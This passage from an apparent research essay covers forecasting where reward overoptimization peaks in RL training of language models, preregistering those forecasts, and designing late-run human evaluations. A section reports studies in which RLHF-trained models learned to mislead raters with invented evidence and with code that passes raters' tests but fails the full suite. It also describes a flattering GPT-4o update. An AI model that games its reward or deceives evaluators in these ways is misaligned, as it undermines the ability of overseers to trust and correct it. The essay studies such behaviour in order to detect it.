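Best-of-n can't replace long training, though, because its KL grows so slowly with n. Even reaching the start of the example's fitted range, d = 5, would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, and d = 10 would take more than 10^43. KL isn't directly comparable between the two methods, and best-of-n can overoptimize a weak reward model at a much lower KL than reinforcement learning. But it can only select from answers that the starting policy already gives. An exploit that appears once in a billion answers will almost never turn up in a pool of 60,000. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous policy, so behavior that starts out that rare can become common through a series of small steps. Gao and colleagues also found that gold reward peaked higher under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, so a developer can't use one method's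 peak for the other.

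## Can the peak be predicted before the run? Preregistered forecasts

A team running a sweep can hide the gold scores of its largest configurations until it has finished its predictions. A frontier developer usually has one run at full scale and watches the scores as they come in, so it has to preregister its forecast to show that the forecast came before the results.

### Why a curve fitted afterwards proves little

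Anyone who fits a curve to a finished run has to choose a functional form, the stretch of training to fit, a gold measure and a way to smooth noisy scores. With four options for the form and three for each of the others, there are 108 possible analyses. Some will probably put the peak in the right place by luck, and a researcher who stops at the first one that looks right may not notice that they chose it for its result.

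*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on social media. With the same data and model specification, researchers could predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten reposts, but could explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. The first prediction is easy because few posts reach ten. Researchers could have reported either figure as the answer to whether reposts are predictable.

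In reinforcement learning, the result can depend on the fitting window. The power law that Khatri and colleagues tried gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to a late stretch of their longest run, such as GPU-hours 30,000 to 60,000. A researcher who already knew the ceiling could have picked that window and reported a success. The limits set in the fitting software can also affect the result, so a registration should include them. For their S-shaped curve, Khatri and colleagues searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, though their result of 0.645 was well inside those limits.

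Smoothing with a trailing average over 100 steps puts the peak about 50 steps too late. Without smoothing, the highest score is partly luck. If ten checkpoints near the top are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.15 too high on average. The choice of gold measure also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, scores on single benchmarks were less stable than their average, so a team that decides after the run which benchmarks to average could shift the peak considerably.

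### How far a small error moves the peak

Suppose small runs give a ratio α/β of 4. Under the reinforcement learning form, gold reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1 = 3, so d is 20.1 and the KL is 403 nats. If the true β is 10% larger and α is unchanged, the ratio is 3.64, d at the peak is 14.0 and the KL is about 195 nats. A 10% error in β therefore roughly halves the peak KL. For best-of-n, where the peak is at d = α/(2β), the same error lowers the peak KL by only 17%.

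The height of the peak is less sensitive. In the reinforcement learning example it falls by 24%, and a developer who trained to a KL of 403 anyway would still get about 92% of the gain available at the true peak. The loss is small because the curve is nearly flat at the top, which also makes the peak hard to locate even after the run. If the true peak is at 403 nats, gold reward is within 1% of its maximum from about 300 to 530 nats.

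Errors in the two coefficients usually cancel in part, because the fitted curve must pass through the data. If the small runs center on d = 7 and β is 10% larger, α must be about 5% larger for the curve to still match them there. The predicted peak is then at 278 nats, compared with 195 if only β changes. Changing one coefficient at a time exaggerates the uncertainty, so a team should refit both together.

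### Getting an interval from the small runs

With this much sensitivity, a single predicted KL is almost certain to be wrong, so a useful forecast is an interval. A team can get one by resampling its small runs:

1. From each cell of the sweep, draw runs at random with replacement until the cell has as many as before.
2. Refit α and β in every cell and extend their trends to the large run.
3. Calculate the KL and the gold reward at the peak.
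4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

The team should resample whole runs rather than single checkpoints. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows the same principle in a benchmark of training forecasts. It resamples all runs that branched off one another as a group, since they share part of their history.

If the resampled ratios have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the 80% interval for the peak runs from 242 to 674 nats. The upper end is 2.8 times the lower end, whereas the same spread would give a factor of only 1.3 for best-of-n.

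The real uncertainty is larger, because resampling one form captures only the noise between seeds. The team should repeat the procedure with the rival forms and give more weight to those that predicted the medium-sized cells well from the smallest ones. The fitted curve describes an average, but the large run is a single run, so the team should also account for variation between runs, for example by adding to each draw the deviation of a randomly chosen small run from its cell's average. The team can check the resulting intervals by forecasting its largest available cells from the others, and widen the intervals if too many observed peaks fall outside them.

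### What to register

Hofman and colleagues propose registering a predictive model in two parts, the first before training and the second after choosing the final model but before testing it. This suits overoptimization well because a team can register its methods before the small runs and its numerical forecast before the large one. The example here uses made-up coefficients with a ratio of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

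| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| **Before the small runs** | |
| Recipe | Initial policy, reward, data order and algorithm of the large run, with a rule that sets the batch size from compute |
| Gold measure | A named reward model, larger than the policy and not used in training, scoring answers to 2,000 fixed prompts |
| Evaluation schedule | Every 100 steps, including the branch past the peak |
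| Candidate forms and fitting | Logarithmic, quadratic and plateau forms; no data below d = 2; search limits for each coefficient |
| Smoothing and definition of a peak | Centered average of five checkpoints; a peak counts once gold reward has fallen by more than twice its standard error |
| Exclusions | Only runs that hardware failures cut short, and reward models with less than 55% accuracy on held-out comparisons |
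| **Before the large run** | |
| Form and coefficients | R = d(0.8 − 0.2 log d) |
| KL at the peak | Median 403; 80% interval 242 to 674; 95% interval 184 to 884 |
| Gold reward at the peak | Median 4.0 standard deviations; 80% interval 3.6 to 4.6 |
| End of the run | Main run stops at d = 15; a branch continues to d = 39 |
| Scoring rule | Pinball loss on the logarithm of the KL, compared with a naive forecast |
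| Failure | A peak outside the 95% interval, or no peak by the end of the branch |

Developers often don't know the final hyperparameters in advance. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that they could register the tuning procedure instead. A preregistered rule for excluding runs matters because a collapse in gold reward can look like a technical fault, and a team could drop the run in good faith.

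Evaluations should be frequent during the run. Zhao and colleagues found that forecasts were much worse for runs that individuals had uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face than for runs from organized projects. The uploaded logs had about 7 data points, compared with 59 for the others. Thinning the denser logs to match, with similar noise, reproduced 95% of the gap, even for curves fitted in hindsight.

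A developer can register a forecast without disclosing the recipe by publishing a cryptographic hash of the forecast document and releasing the document later. The hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the document. However, the developer could file ten different forecasts and release only the most accurate one, so the public record should show how many it filed for each run.

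### Scoring the forecast

Pinball loss rewards intervals that are as narrow as the forecaster's knowledge allows. For a forecast f of the quantile q, and an outcome y, it is

q(y − f) if y is at least f, and (1 − q)(f − y) if y is smaller

*SimHack* scored forecasts of hacking with a quantile loss at q = 0.2, which penalized late forecasts four times as heavily as early ones. To score a forecast of the peak, a team can add up the losses for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. It should compute them on the logarithm of the KL, since forecasting errors tend to be multiplicative.

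A vaguer forecast could have the same median as the example's but an interval twice as wide on the logarithmic scale. If the peak comes at 403 nats, the example's forecast has a loss of 0.10 and the vaguer one 0.21. If the peak comes at 195 nats, the vaguer forecast has the lower loss, 0.57 against 0.68. A team therefore does best on average by reporting its actual uncertainty.

The loss means little unless it is compared with that of a naive forecast. A good naive forecast is that the large policy will peak at the same KL as the small ones, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues saw with their two policies. Extrapolating a trend in the coefficients is useful only if it gives a lower loss than this.

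Missing an 80% interval once is weak evidence against a method, because even a well-calibrated forecaster misses one time in five, so the example counts a forecast as failed only if the peak falls outside the 95% interval. A maximum width would also be reasonable, since an interval from 10 to 10,000 nats would almost always contain the peak but would not help anyone plan a run. With ten registered runs, researchers could test coverage directly. Well-calibrated 80% intervals should contain about eight of the ten peaks, and would contain five or fewer only about 3% of the time.

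### Runs that stop before the peak

A developer who trusts the forecast will stop the run before gold reward is due to fall. The run then shows only that the peak would have come after the last checkpoint, which statisticians call a censored observation. Developers are therefore least likely to test the forecasts they rely on most. Leaving censored runs out of the record would make the remaining peaks misleadingly early, because runs with late peaks are the most likely to stop before reaching them.

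The best solution is to train a branch, which is a copy of a checkpoint from the main run that the developer keeps training under the same recipe and scoring with the registered gold measure. The developer releases the main policy and uses the branch only for measurement. The copy should come from before any final reduction in the learning rate, because that reduction would change how fast the branch moves. The reward model should stay the same, because a new one could postpone the decline. Exploits may be common in a policy trained past its peak, so the developer should contain the branch and never deploy it.

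How far the run should go past the predicted peak depends on how noisy the gold reward measurements are. Under the reinforcement learning form, gold reward is 3% below its peak at 1.25 times the peak distance and 11% below at 1.5 times. The example's branch runs to d = 39, which is 1.5 times the upper end of the 80% interval, so a decline should be clearly visible even if the peak comes at that upper end. If d grows in proportion to steps, this takes nearly twice as many steps as reaching the median forecast. A developer without enough compute for that could stop at d = 30 and accept a weaker test, or run the branch on its second-largest policy.

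Some branches will still end without a peak. To score them, the team can use the endpoint as the outcome and substitute it for every forecast quantile beyond it. If a run stops at 150 nats without a peak, the example's forecast has a loss of zero, but so does any forecast of a later peak, so the result is not evidence for the example's forecast. If the branch reaches 1,000 nats without a peak, the loss is 0.95. The forecast gave that outcome a probability of only about 1%, so it would have failed badly, though developers would welcome an error in that direction.

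A registration should also include forecasts of gold reward at scheduled checkpoints, so that the team can check some of them even if the run is short. Zhao and colleagues ask for such forecasts, with three quantiles at each of eight points. But agreement before the peak is weak evidence about what happens after it, since rival curves can be almost identical until the peak.

### What others have forecast in advance

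The best-known precedent is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code. It based the prediction on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute and used no partial results from the run. It also registered forecasts for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, before training finished.

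For HumanEval, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It fitted

−average log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is compute, and α and k are constants unrelated to those in the overoptimization curves. The report plots the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other groups did almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI gave no intervals, so readers can't judge whether that miss was within the expected error.

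The same report shows that extrapolating a trend can fail. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster who extended the decline would have got the direction wrong. OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before starting future large runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

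Marin, an open lab that records its experiments as public GitHub issues, has since registered forecasts for large pretraining runs. According to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, one forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) describes another forecast, for a 129-billion-parameter model. The registered loss was 2.252, and the actual loss was lower. This is still a forecasting error, and only a prediction interval can show whether it was large.

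These forecasts show that developers can register predictions for very large runs and get them right. They are much weaker evidence about overoptimization. Pretraining reduces the same kind of loss that the forecasts predict, so there is no separate gold reward that could start to fall. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a way to forecast benchmarks whose scores stay near chance in small runs. The team first forecasts the probability that the model assigns to correct answers, which improves smoothly, and then converts it to accuracy. A similar conversion might help forecast a gold measure that small policies can barely move.

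Reinforcement learning runs have been harder to forecast than smooth loss curves. Zhao and colleagues gave forecasters the first 20% of a run, along with its configuration, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On smooth loss curves, the best curve-fitting method scored 0.62 and the best language model 0.66. On reinforcement learning runs, mostly reward curves, the scores were 0.13 and 0.43. Small models that the researchers trained on public runs matched the best language models on loss curves but did worse than repeating the last value on reinforcement learning runs.

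Someone forecasting a gold-reward peak before training would have no data from the large run, and gold reward is probably harder to predict than the reward that training optimizes. But the forecaster would have a set of small runs designed for the purpose. These may help substantially, since Zhao and colleagues found that showing a language model three related runs cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39%.

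No public forecast of a large reinforcement learning run from 2025 or 2026 meets the standard set out here. Khatri and colleagues based their ScaleRL forecast on the first half of the same run, and they don't report registering it. Lyu and colleagues recorded their forecasts before training, but those forecasts were about which exploit would appear first in a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

Preregistration is still unusual in machine learning, although major conferences have held workshops for preregistered papers only. Hofman and colleagues tried their template with six PhD students, who used it for a task of predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Five saw clear value in it. But when the researchers asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, half of the six described going back to the test data, which would make the reported accuracy unreliable unless they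 disclosed it. A registration for a training run therefore needs someone other than the forecasters to hold the gold scores or check the analysis.

### When the recipe changes during the run

Developers might object that large runs rarely follow their original plan. Marin explicitly planned to make changes while training its 32-billion-parameter model, and had to deal with an unstable loss at around 70,000 to 80,000 steps. If the developer abandons a recipe halfway, a forecast for that recipe seems to test nothing.

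The developer can handle this by logging each amendment before seeing the results it affects. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes the usual rule of following the plan as closely as possible and reporting any divergence. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg et al., 2021) mentions that some qualitative researchers treat a registration as a document to update throughout a project. For a training run, each time-stamped entry would give the step, the change, the reason, the gold scores the team had already seen and a new forecast for the rest of the run.

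The team has to register its forecast before seeing the results it predicts. Two students in Hofman and colleagues' trial thought they could keep revising their registration after seeing test results, which would defeat its purpose. An amended forecast should count only for later checkpoints, and the team should report its score next to the original's. If the original does badly and the amended one does well, small runs can still help plan the next stretch of training, but they didn't predict the whole run.

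A developer might respond to a fall in gold reward by changing the training recipe, for example by replacing the reward model. If gold reward then recovers, the record might appear to show a run that never peaked. Under the registered definition, the run has peaked once gold reward falls by more than twice the standard error, even if it later recovers. If the developer intervenes before then, the original forecast is censored at that step. Continuing a short branch under the old recipe would show whether the decline was real.

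## Would people agree with the gold score? Human evaluation late in long runs

A registered forecast can be right about the gold score and still wrong about quality, because the gold measure is usually another model. Gao and colleagues' curves, for example, show how one model's scores diverge from another's. People might stop preferring the policy's newer answers well before the gold score peaks, or well after. A few early studies asked people directly, but nobody has published human evaluations from late in a frontier run.

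### What a gold model leaves out

A gold reward model learns from human comparisons, which can be wrong. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired crowdworkers to compare answers from early Anthropic models. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. A gold model trained on such labels might score an answer higher for including a dead link.

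Errors that the gold model shares with the proxy can delay the measured peak, and they exaggerate the gains before it. Suppose each model's score is the sum of the answer's true quality, an error that both models make, and an error unique to that model, all independent and normally distributed. Optimizing the proxy then raises each part of its score in proportion to that part's variance. If quality has a variance of 1 and each error has a variance of 0.25, two thirds of any gain in proxy reward is quality, one sixth is shared error, and one sixth is the proxy's own error. The gold score rises with quality and the shared error, so it overstates the improvement in quality by a quarter.

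Gao and colleagues' method creates some of this overlap because their proxies learned from the gold model's labels. If the gold model wrongly favors long answers, the proxy learns to favor them too, and the experiment counts that as correct. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* makes the similar point that the gold model is itself a proxy, so real models will diverge from human preferences somewhat differently.

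### The early human measurements

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used human labelers to measure the rise and fall of summary quality, two years before Gao and colleagues did it with a model. The researchers trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, and varied the strength of the KL penalty to get policies at different distances from the starting point. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own.

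Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. Three of the policies trained against this reward model had KLs of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats. Another, at 250 nats, had almost stopped writing normal English. Its summary of a post about taking up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby," and its other summaries followed much the same template. The summaries still gave a rough idea of the posts.

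These policies came from separate runs with different penalties, not from checkpoints of one long run. That is probably a fair substitute, since Gao and colleagues found that the penalty hardly affected gold reward at a given KL. But it can't show how one policy's answers change during training.

*Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL of roughly 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. OpenAI hoped that better reward models and training methods would allow much larger KLs, so the figure is a poor guide to current runs. The post also explicitly set aside the problem that human preferences can fail to measure what people care about.

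*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), another OpenAI project, tested whether a separate reward model could stand in for people. The researchers trained GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web, and trained a "validation" reward model on comparisons that the proxy had not seen. In 68% of comparisons, people preferred best-of-64 answers to those of a baseline model that only imitated human demonstrations. After reinforcement learning, people preferred the answers to the baseline's only 58% of the time. The validation model predicted human preferences well for best-of-n, but the researchers excluded reinforcement learning from that claim. The evidence that a held-out model can replace people therefore comes from a method that moved the policy only about 3 nats.

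Bai and colleagues used a similar check on reinforcement learning itself. They split their comparisons in half and trained one preference model on each half, calling them the train and test models. They then trained policies against the train model and scored them with both, for seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the train model gave higher scores. Larger preference models were more robust.

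A gap between the two scores is good evidence of overoptimization, but finding no gap only weakly suggests that the policy isn't overoptimized. Both models learned from the same crowdworkers, so if crowdworkers like dead links, both models will probably give them high scores, and the error cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other. Bai and colleagues warned about such correlated failures and considered it more rigorous to have crowdworkers compare snapshots from different points in training, which they did for some policies. Those policies improved considerably, but the crowdworkers' ratings did not match what the preference models had predicted.

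They also found a case of overoptimization that an average score could have hidden. Some policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as telling the user to see a therapist. They concluded that these policies were overoptimized for harmlessness but underoptimized for helpfulness. A human evaluation should therefore report results separately for each kind of prompt.

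### Forecasting human gain from repeated ratings

Asking people to rate every checkpoint is expensive, so it would help to forecast their ratings. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) does this using a fixed set of answers, each with a proxy score and at least two human ratings. It models optimization as giving more weight to answers with high proxy scores, in proportion to e^(tr), where r is the proxy score and t is small.

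If J is the human rating, this raises the average rating by about t · Cov(J, r). The KL is about t²σ_r²/2, where σ_r is the spread of proxy rewards. Solving for t gives

human gain ≈ √(2 · KL) · Cov(J, r)/σ_r = ρσ_J √(2 · KL)

where ρ is the correlation between proxy rewards and human ratings, and σ_J is the spread of human ratings. This is the same as the KL part of Aouad and colleagues' limit, multiplied by how well the proxy correlates with people.

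Choi and colleagues add a second term, proportional to the KL, that corrects for how good the answers with extreme proxy scores really are. With d as the square root of the KL (they use d for the KL itself), the forecast is

human gain = A · d + B · d²

This has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and −B in place of β, but it is an approximation that holds only near the starting point. A negative B means gains are slowing, but it doesn't imply that they will eventually reverse.

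The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items and forecast the gain on the rest. At a KL of 0.10 nats, the average error was 4% to 10% of the average gain for summaries, translations and stories when one person's ratings served as the proxy, and 17% when GPT-4o's scores did. These forecasts are good, but they cover very little optimization, since even best-of-2 has a KL of about 0.19 nats. OpenAI's turning point of 10 nats is 100 times as far in KL and 10 times as far in d. The example preregistration forecast had a median peak of 403 nats, which is about 4,000 times as far in KL and more than 60 times as far in d.

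The forecast did much worse in actual training, even at a small KL. Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO and scored it with a separate reward model instead of human raters. At an average KL of 0.04, the gain was 0.021, about half of the 0.042 that ideal reweighting of the same answers would have achieved. The forecast was off by 0.017 on average, only slightly less than the error from predicting no gain.

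The method could still show early on whether a gold model is a good substitute for people. A team could calculate the proxy's correlation with the gold model's scores and with people's ratings of the same answers. If the correlation were 0.6 with the gold model and 0.4 with people, the gold score would overstate the early gain by half, measured in standard deviations. A gold model that fails this check isn't worth using for a long run. Passing wouldn't rule out errors later in the run, so the team would also need people to rate answers from late checkpoints.

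### Designing a late-run study

If the team forecasts that the model-scored gold reward will peak at a distance of d = 20, it needs at least three checkpoints for human evaluation: one at about d = 10, one at d = 20, and one well past that, from the branch that the team trains only for measurement. If the gold score peaks somewhere else, the team should add a checkpoint there.

Raters choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. The answers appear in random order, and the raters don't know which checkpoint wrote which. The prompts should be new to both the policy and the reward model. None of the raters should have labeled data for the reward model, because the policy may have learned to exploit those labelers' habits.

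Policies often learn to write longer answers, so human evaluations need to account for length separately. Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained about a third of the advantage of their larger human-feedback policy over supervised training. They estimated this with a model that predicts each preference from the policies that wrote the two summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. A late-run study should report results with and without adjusting for length, because some of the extra length may be useful.

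Raters' standards can also change over a long project. The simplest protection is to save the checkpoints and have people compare them all during the same weeks, in mixed order. If the team wants results during training, it can repeat one earlier comparison in every batch, as Stiennon and colleagues did in most of theirs, and check that the result stays constant.

For a true preference share p, the number of comparisons needed to detect a difference from 50% is approximately

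n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.25/(p − 0.5)² = 1.96/(p − 0.5)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, 0.84 to 80% power (the probability of detecting a real difference), and 0.25 is the variance of a nearly even vote. (The 1.96 on the right is the same number by coincidence.) Detecting a 55% preference takes about 784 comparisons, and detecting a 52% preference takes 4,900.

In the preregistration example, gold reward peaks at 4 standard deviations above the starting policy. Suppose people's judgments of quality match the gold score, and the scores of answers from each checkpoint vary independently with a standard deviation of one. If two checkpoints' average scores differ by g standard deviations, the team should expect people to prefer the higher-scoring checkpoint's answer with probability Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

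Real raters make mistakes, which pull the result toward 50%. If every rater picks the better answer with probability q, the lead over 50% is multiplied by 2q − 1, so the number of comparisons needed is multiplied by 1/(2q − 1)². Two raters then agree on a share a = q² + (1 − q)² of pairs, so this second multiplier equals 1/(2a − 1). Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed on about 71% of pairs of summaries from a supervised policy, but on only 60.4% of pairs from a policy of the same size after reinforcement learning. The second figure has a standard error of 6 points, but answers could plausibly become harder to compare as they improve. At 60.4% agreement, a study needs 4.8 times as many comparisons as it would with raters who made no mistakes.

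| Checkpoint compared with the one at the peak | Gap in gold reward (standard deviations) | Preference for the peak, error-free raters | Comparisons, error-free raters | Comparisons, raters who agree 60.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At half the peak distance | 0.62 | 67% | 70 | 330 |
| At 1.25 times the peak distance | 0.12 | 53% | 1,800 | 8,700 |
| At 1.5 times the peak distance | 0.43 | 62% | 135 | 650 |

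The last column is probably pessimistic, because the 60% figure comes from pairs written by a single policy, and answers from different checkpoints should be easier to tell apart. Even so, people can confirm a decline at 1.5 times the peak distance with fairly few comparisons, but locating the peak precisely would take thousands.

Ties and correlated ratings increase these numbers further. If raters call a fifth of the pairs a tie and the team drops them, 784 comparisons become 980. If five raters judge each pair and their votes have a correlation of 0.2, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 1,760. Using a new prompt for each comparison avoids this second increase. Testing the peak checkpoint against both an earlier and a later one also raises the chance of a false positive. Halving the significance level for each test corrects for this and raises the original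 784 to about 950.

If people prefer the checkpoint at the gold score's peak to both the early and late ones, their judgments roughly match the gold score on where quality starts to fall. If they prefer the early checkpoint to the one at the peak, the gold score peaked too late. A preference for the late checkpoint is harder to interpret, because the gold score may not have reflected real improvement, or the policy may have become better at persuading people.

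### Raters can be fooled

Training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge it. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and compared raters' judgments of the models before and after reinforcement learning.

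The reading task used two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. With all three rewards, people approved of more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The table gives the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct.

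| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% before training to 58.5% after, which is worse than chance. Raters put in at least as much effort after training, since readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed raters' own tests. In one example, its program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the suite and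 often failed the rater's first test.

This matters for a late-run study because more persuasive answers can hide a decline in correctness. Suppose 60% of answers are correct at the peak checkpoint and 50% at a later one, and raters accept 80% of correct answers from both. If they accept wrong answers at the rates Wen and colleagues found in programming before and after training, approval rises from 60% to 64% while correctness falls by 10 points.

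Training pushes the policy toward answers that people like, so it is fairly strong evidence that quality has fallen when people start to prefer earlier answers, but much weaker evidence that quality is still rising when they keep preferring later ones. Wen and colleagues compared only two points in training, so we can't tell from their results when raters start to be misled or whether the effect keeps growing. They also used small models and short time limits, and did not test raters with different levels of skill.

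Something similar happened in production in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, which turned out to be a mistake. The cause may have been the new reward rather than too much training, so the case is weak evidence of where a peak would fall, but it does show why a late-run study shouldn't rely only on quick approval.

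### Checks that are harder to fool

The best protection is to include prompts whose answers an automatic checker can verify, and to keep that checker out of training. When Wen and colleagues trained models on verified correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

A checker can also fail, or mislead readers about why answers got worse. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. The model's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, mostly because its answers grew until they hit the length limit. Only 10.9% still included a properly formatted answer, down from 90%. Of those roughly 35 answers, 66% were correct, compared with 56% of the properly formatted answers before training. A late-run study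 should therefore count missing answers separately from wrong ones and check whether a higher length limit changes the result.

Verified prompts can also correct human ratings on other prompts. If f is the share of wrong answers that raters accept at a given checkpoint, and s is the share of correct ones they accept, then

share correct = (approval − f)/(s − f)

In the example where approval rose from 60% to 64%, this formula recovers the true fall in accuracy from 60% to 50%. The team has to measure f and s separately at each checkpoint, because training changes them. About 110 wrong answers per checkpoint would be enough to detect a rise in f as large as the one in programming. The correction assumes that the policy is equally persuasive on both kinds of prompt, which is doubtful for questions of taste or advice.

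For those questions, the team can give a random subset of the comparisons to experts who have hours for each one and can look things up. Two hundred comparisons would be enough to detect an expert preference of about 60%. The quick raters should judge the same pairs. If they prefer the late checkpoint while the experts prefer the checkpoint at the peak, the quick raters were probably misled.

Software can help raters too, for example by writing tests, criticizing an answer or arguing against it. Wen and colleagues noted that researchers had rarely evaluated such methods on subtle, misleading errors. If the help is also part of training, the policy can learn to exploit it. Nakano and colleagues had their model cite sources so that people could check its claims, but warned that this encouraged it to choose sources that raters would find convincing rather than ones that fairly reflected the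 evidence. An assistant used only for evaluation avoids this problem if it doesn't share the policy's blind spots.

Using several judges per comparison reduces the effect of individual mistakes. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, a single labeler agreed with the researchers on 78% of pairs from a small supervised policy, and a group of labelers on 84%. A panel of AI judges is much cheaper, but its members may make the same mistakes. If the judges' errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten judges has 55% of one judge's error variance, and adding more judges can't bring it below 50%. An AI panel could score every checkpoint and help choose which ones people should compare, but it can't establish whether people agree with the gold score.

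These measures may peak at different points, so the team should preregister which one it will use to locate the peak. A reasonable rule would be to use the checker where answers are verifiable and the experts' judgments everywhere else, and to publish the quick ratings and the gold model's scores alongside them.

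## Why so little of this data exists outside frontier labs

A late-run human study costs far less than the run it evaluates. Suppose general raters earn $30 an hour and take ten minutes per comparison, while experts earn $150 an hour and take three hours. If raters agree on 60% of pairs, comparing the checkpoint at the peak with checkpoints at half and 1.5 times its distance would take about 980 comparisons, or $4,900. Locating the peak more precisely would take another 8,700 comparisons, or $43,500. Two hundred expert comparisons would cost $90,000.

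A university group might not be able to afford sums like these, but a frontier lab can. 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the labs' data budgets to exceed $10 billion this year, and that a single high-quality software engineering task for reinforcement learning now sells for more than $10,000. The 980 quick comparisons would cost about half as much as one such task. The price of labels therefore can't explain why the labs have published no human evaluations from late in their runs.

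### What the training costs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that an hour on an H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China, costs between $1.50 and $3.00. At that price, small experiments are cheap. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, estimates that a run with a 4-billion-parameter model takes about 28 hours on one H100, and warns readers to expect their first one to three runs to fail. At the high end of the public range, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, using thousands of GPUs in a single run.

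| Training | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One 4B run in *What Broke & Why* | 28 (H100) | $42 to $84 |
| All 325 runs in *SimHack* | 9,000 (A100) | $14,000 to $27,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 (H800) | $150,000 to $300,000 |
| The whole study by Khatri and colleagues | 400,000 (GB200) | $600,000 to $1.2 million |
| Reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0.9 to 1.7 million (implied by the cost) | $2.6 million (reported) |

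Prices also differ by chip, and the newer GB200 probably rents for more than $3.00. But money alone doesn't explain the lack of data up to the scale of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, since many research grants are larger than $300,000.

GPU-hours also don't show how much longer the answers have become. Each step of the MiMo run processes about 25,000 answers and between 2.7 and 3.7 billion tokens. All 19.3 million answers in *SimHack* come to at most 30 billion tokens, which the MiMo run processes in 8 to 11 steps. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites Microsoft AI figures for one day of a production run, in which the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and the median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. A university team that trains on mathematics problems saves a lot of compute, but its results may not carry over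 to long tasks, which offer many more opportunities to cheat.

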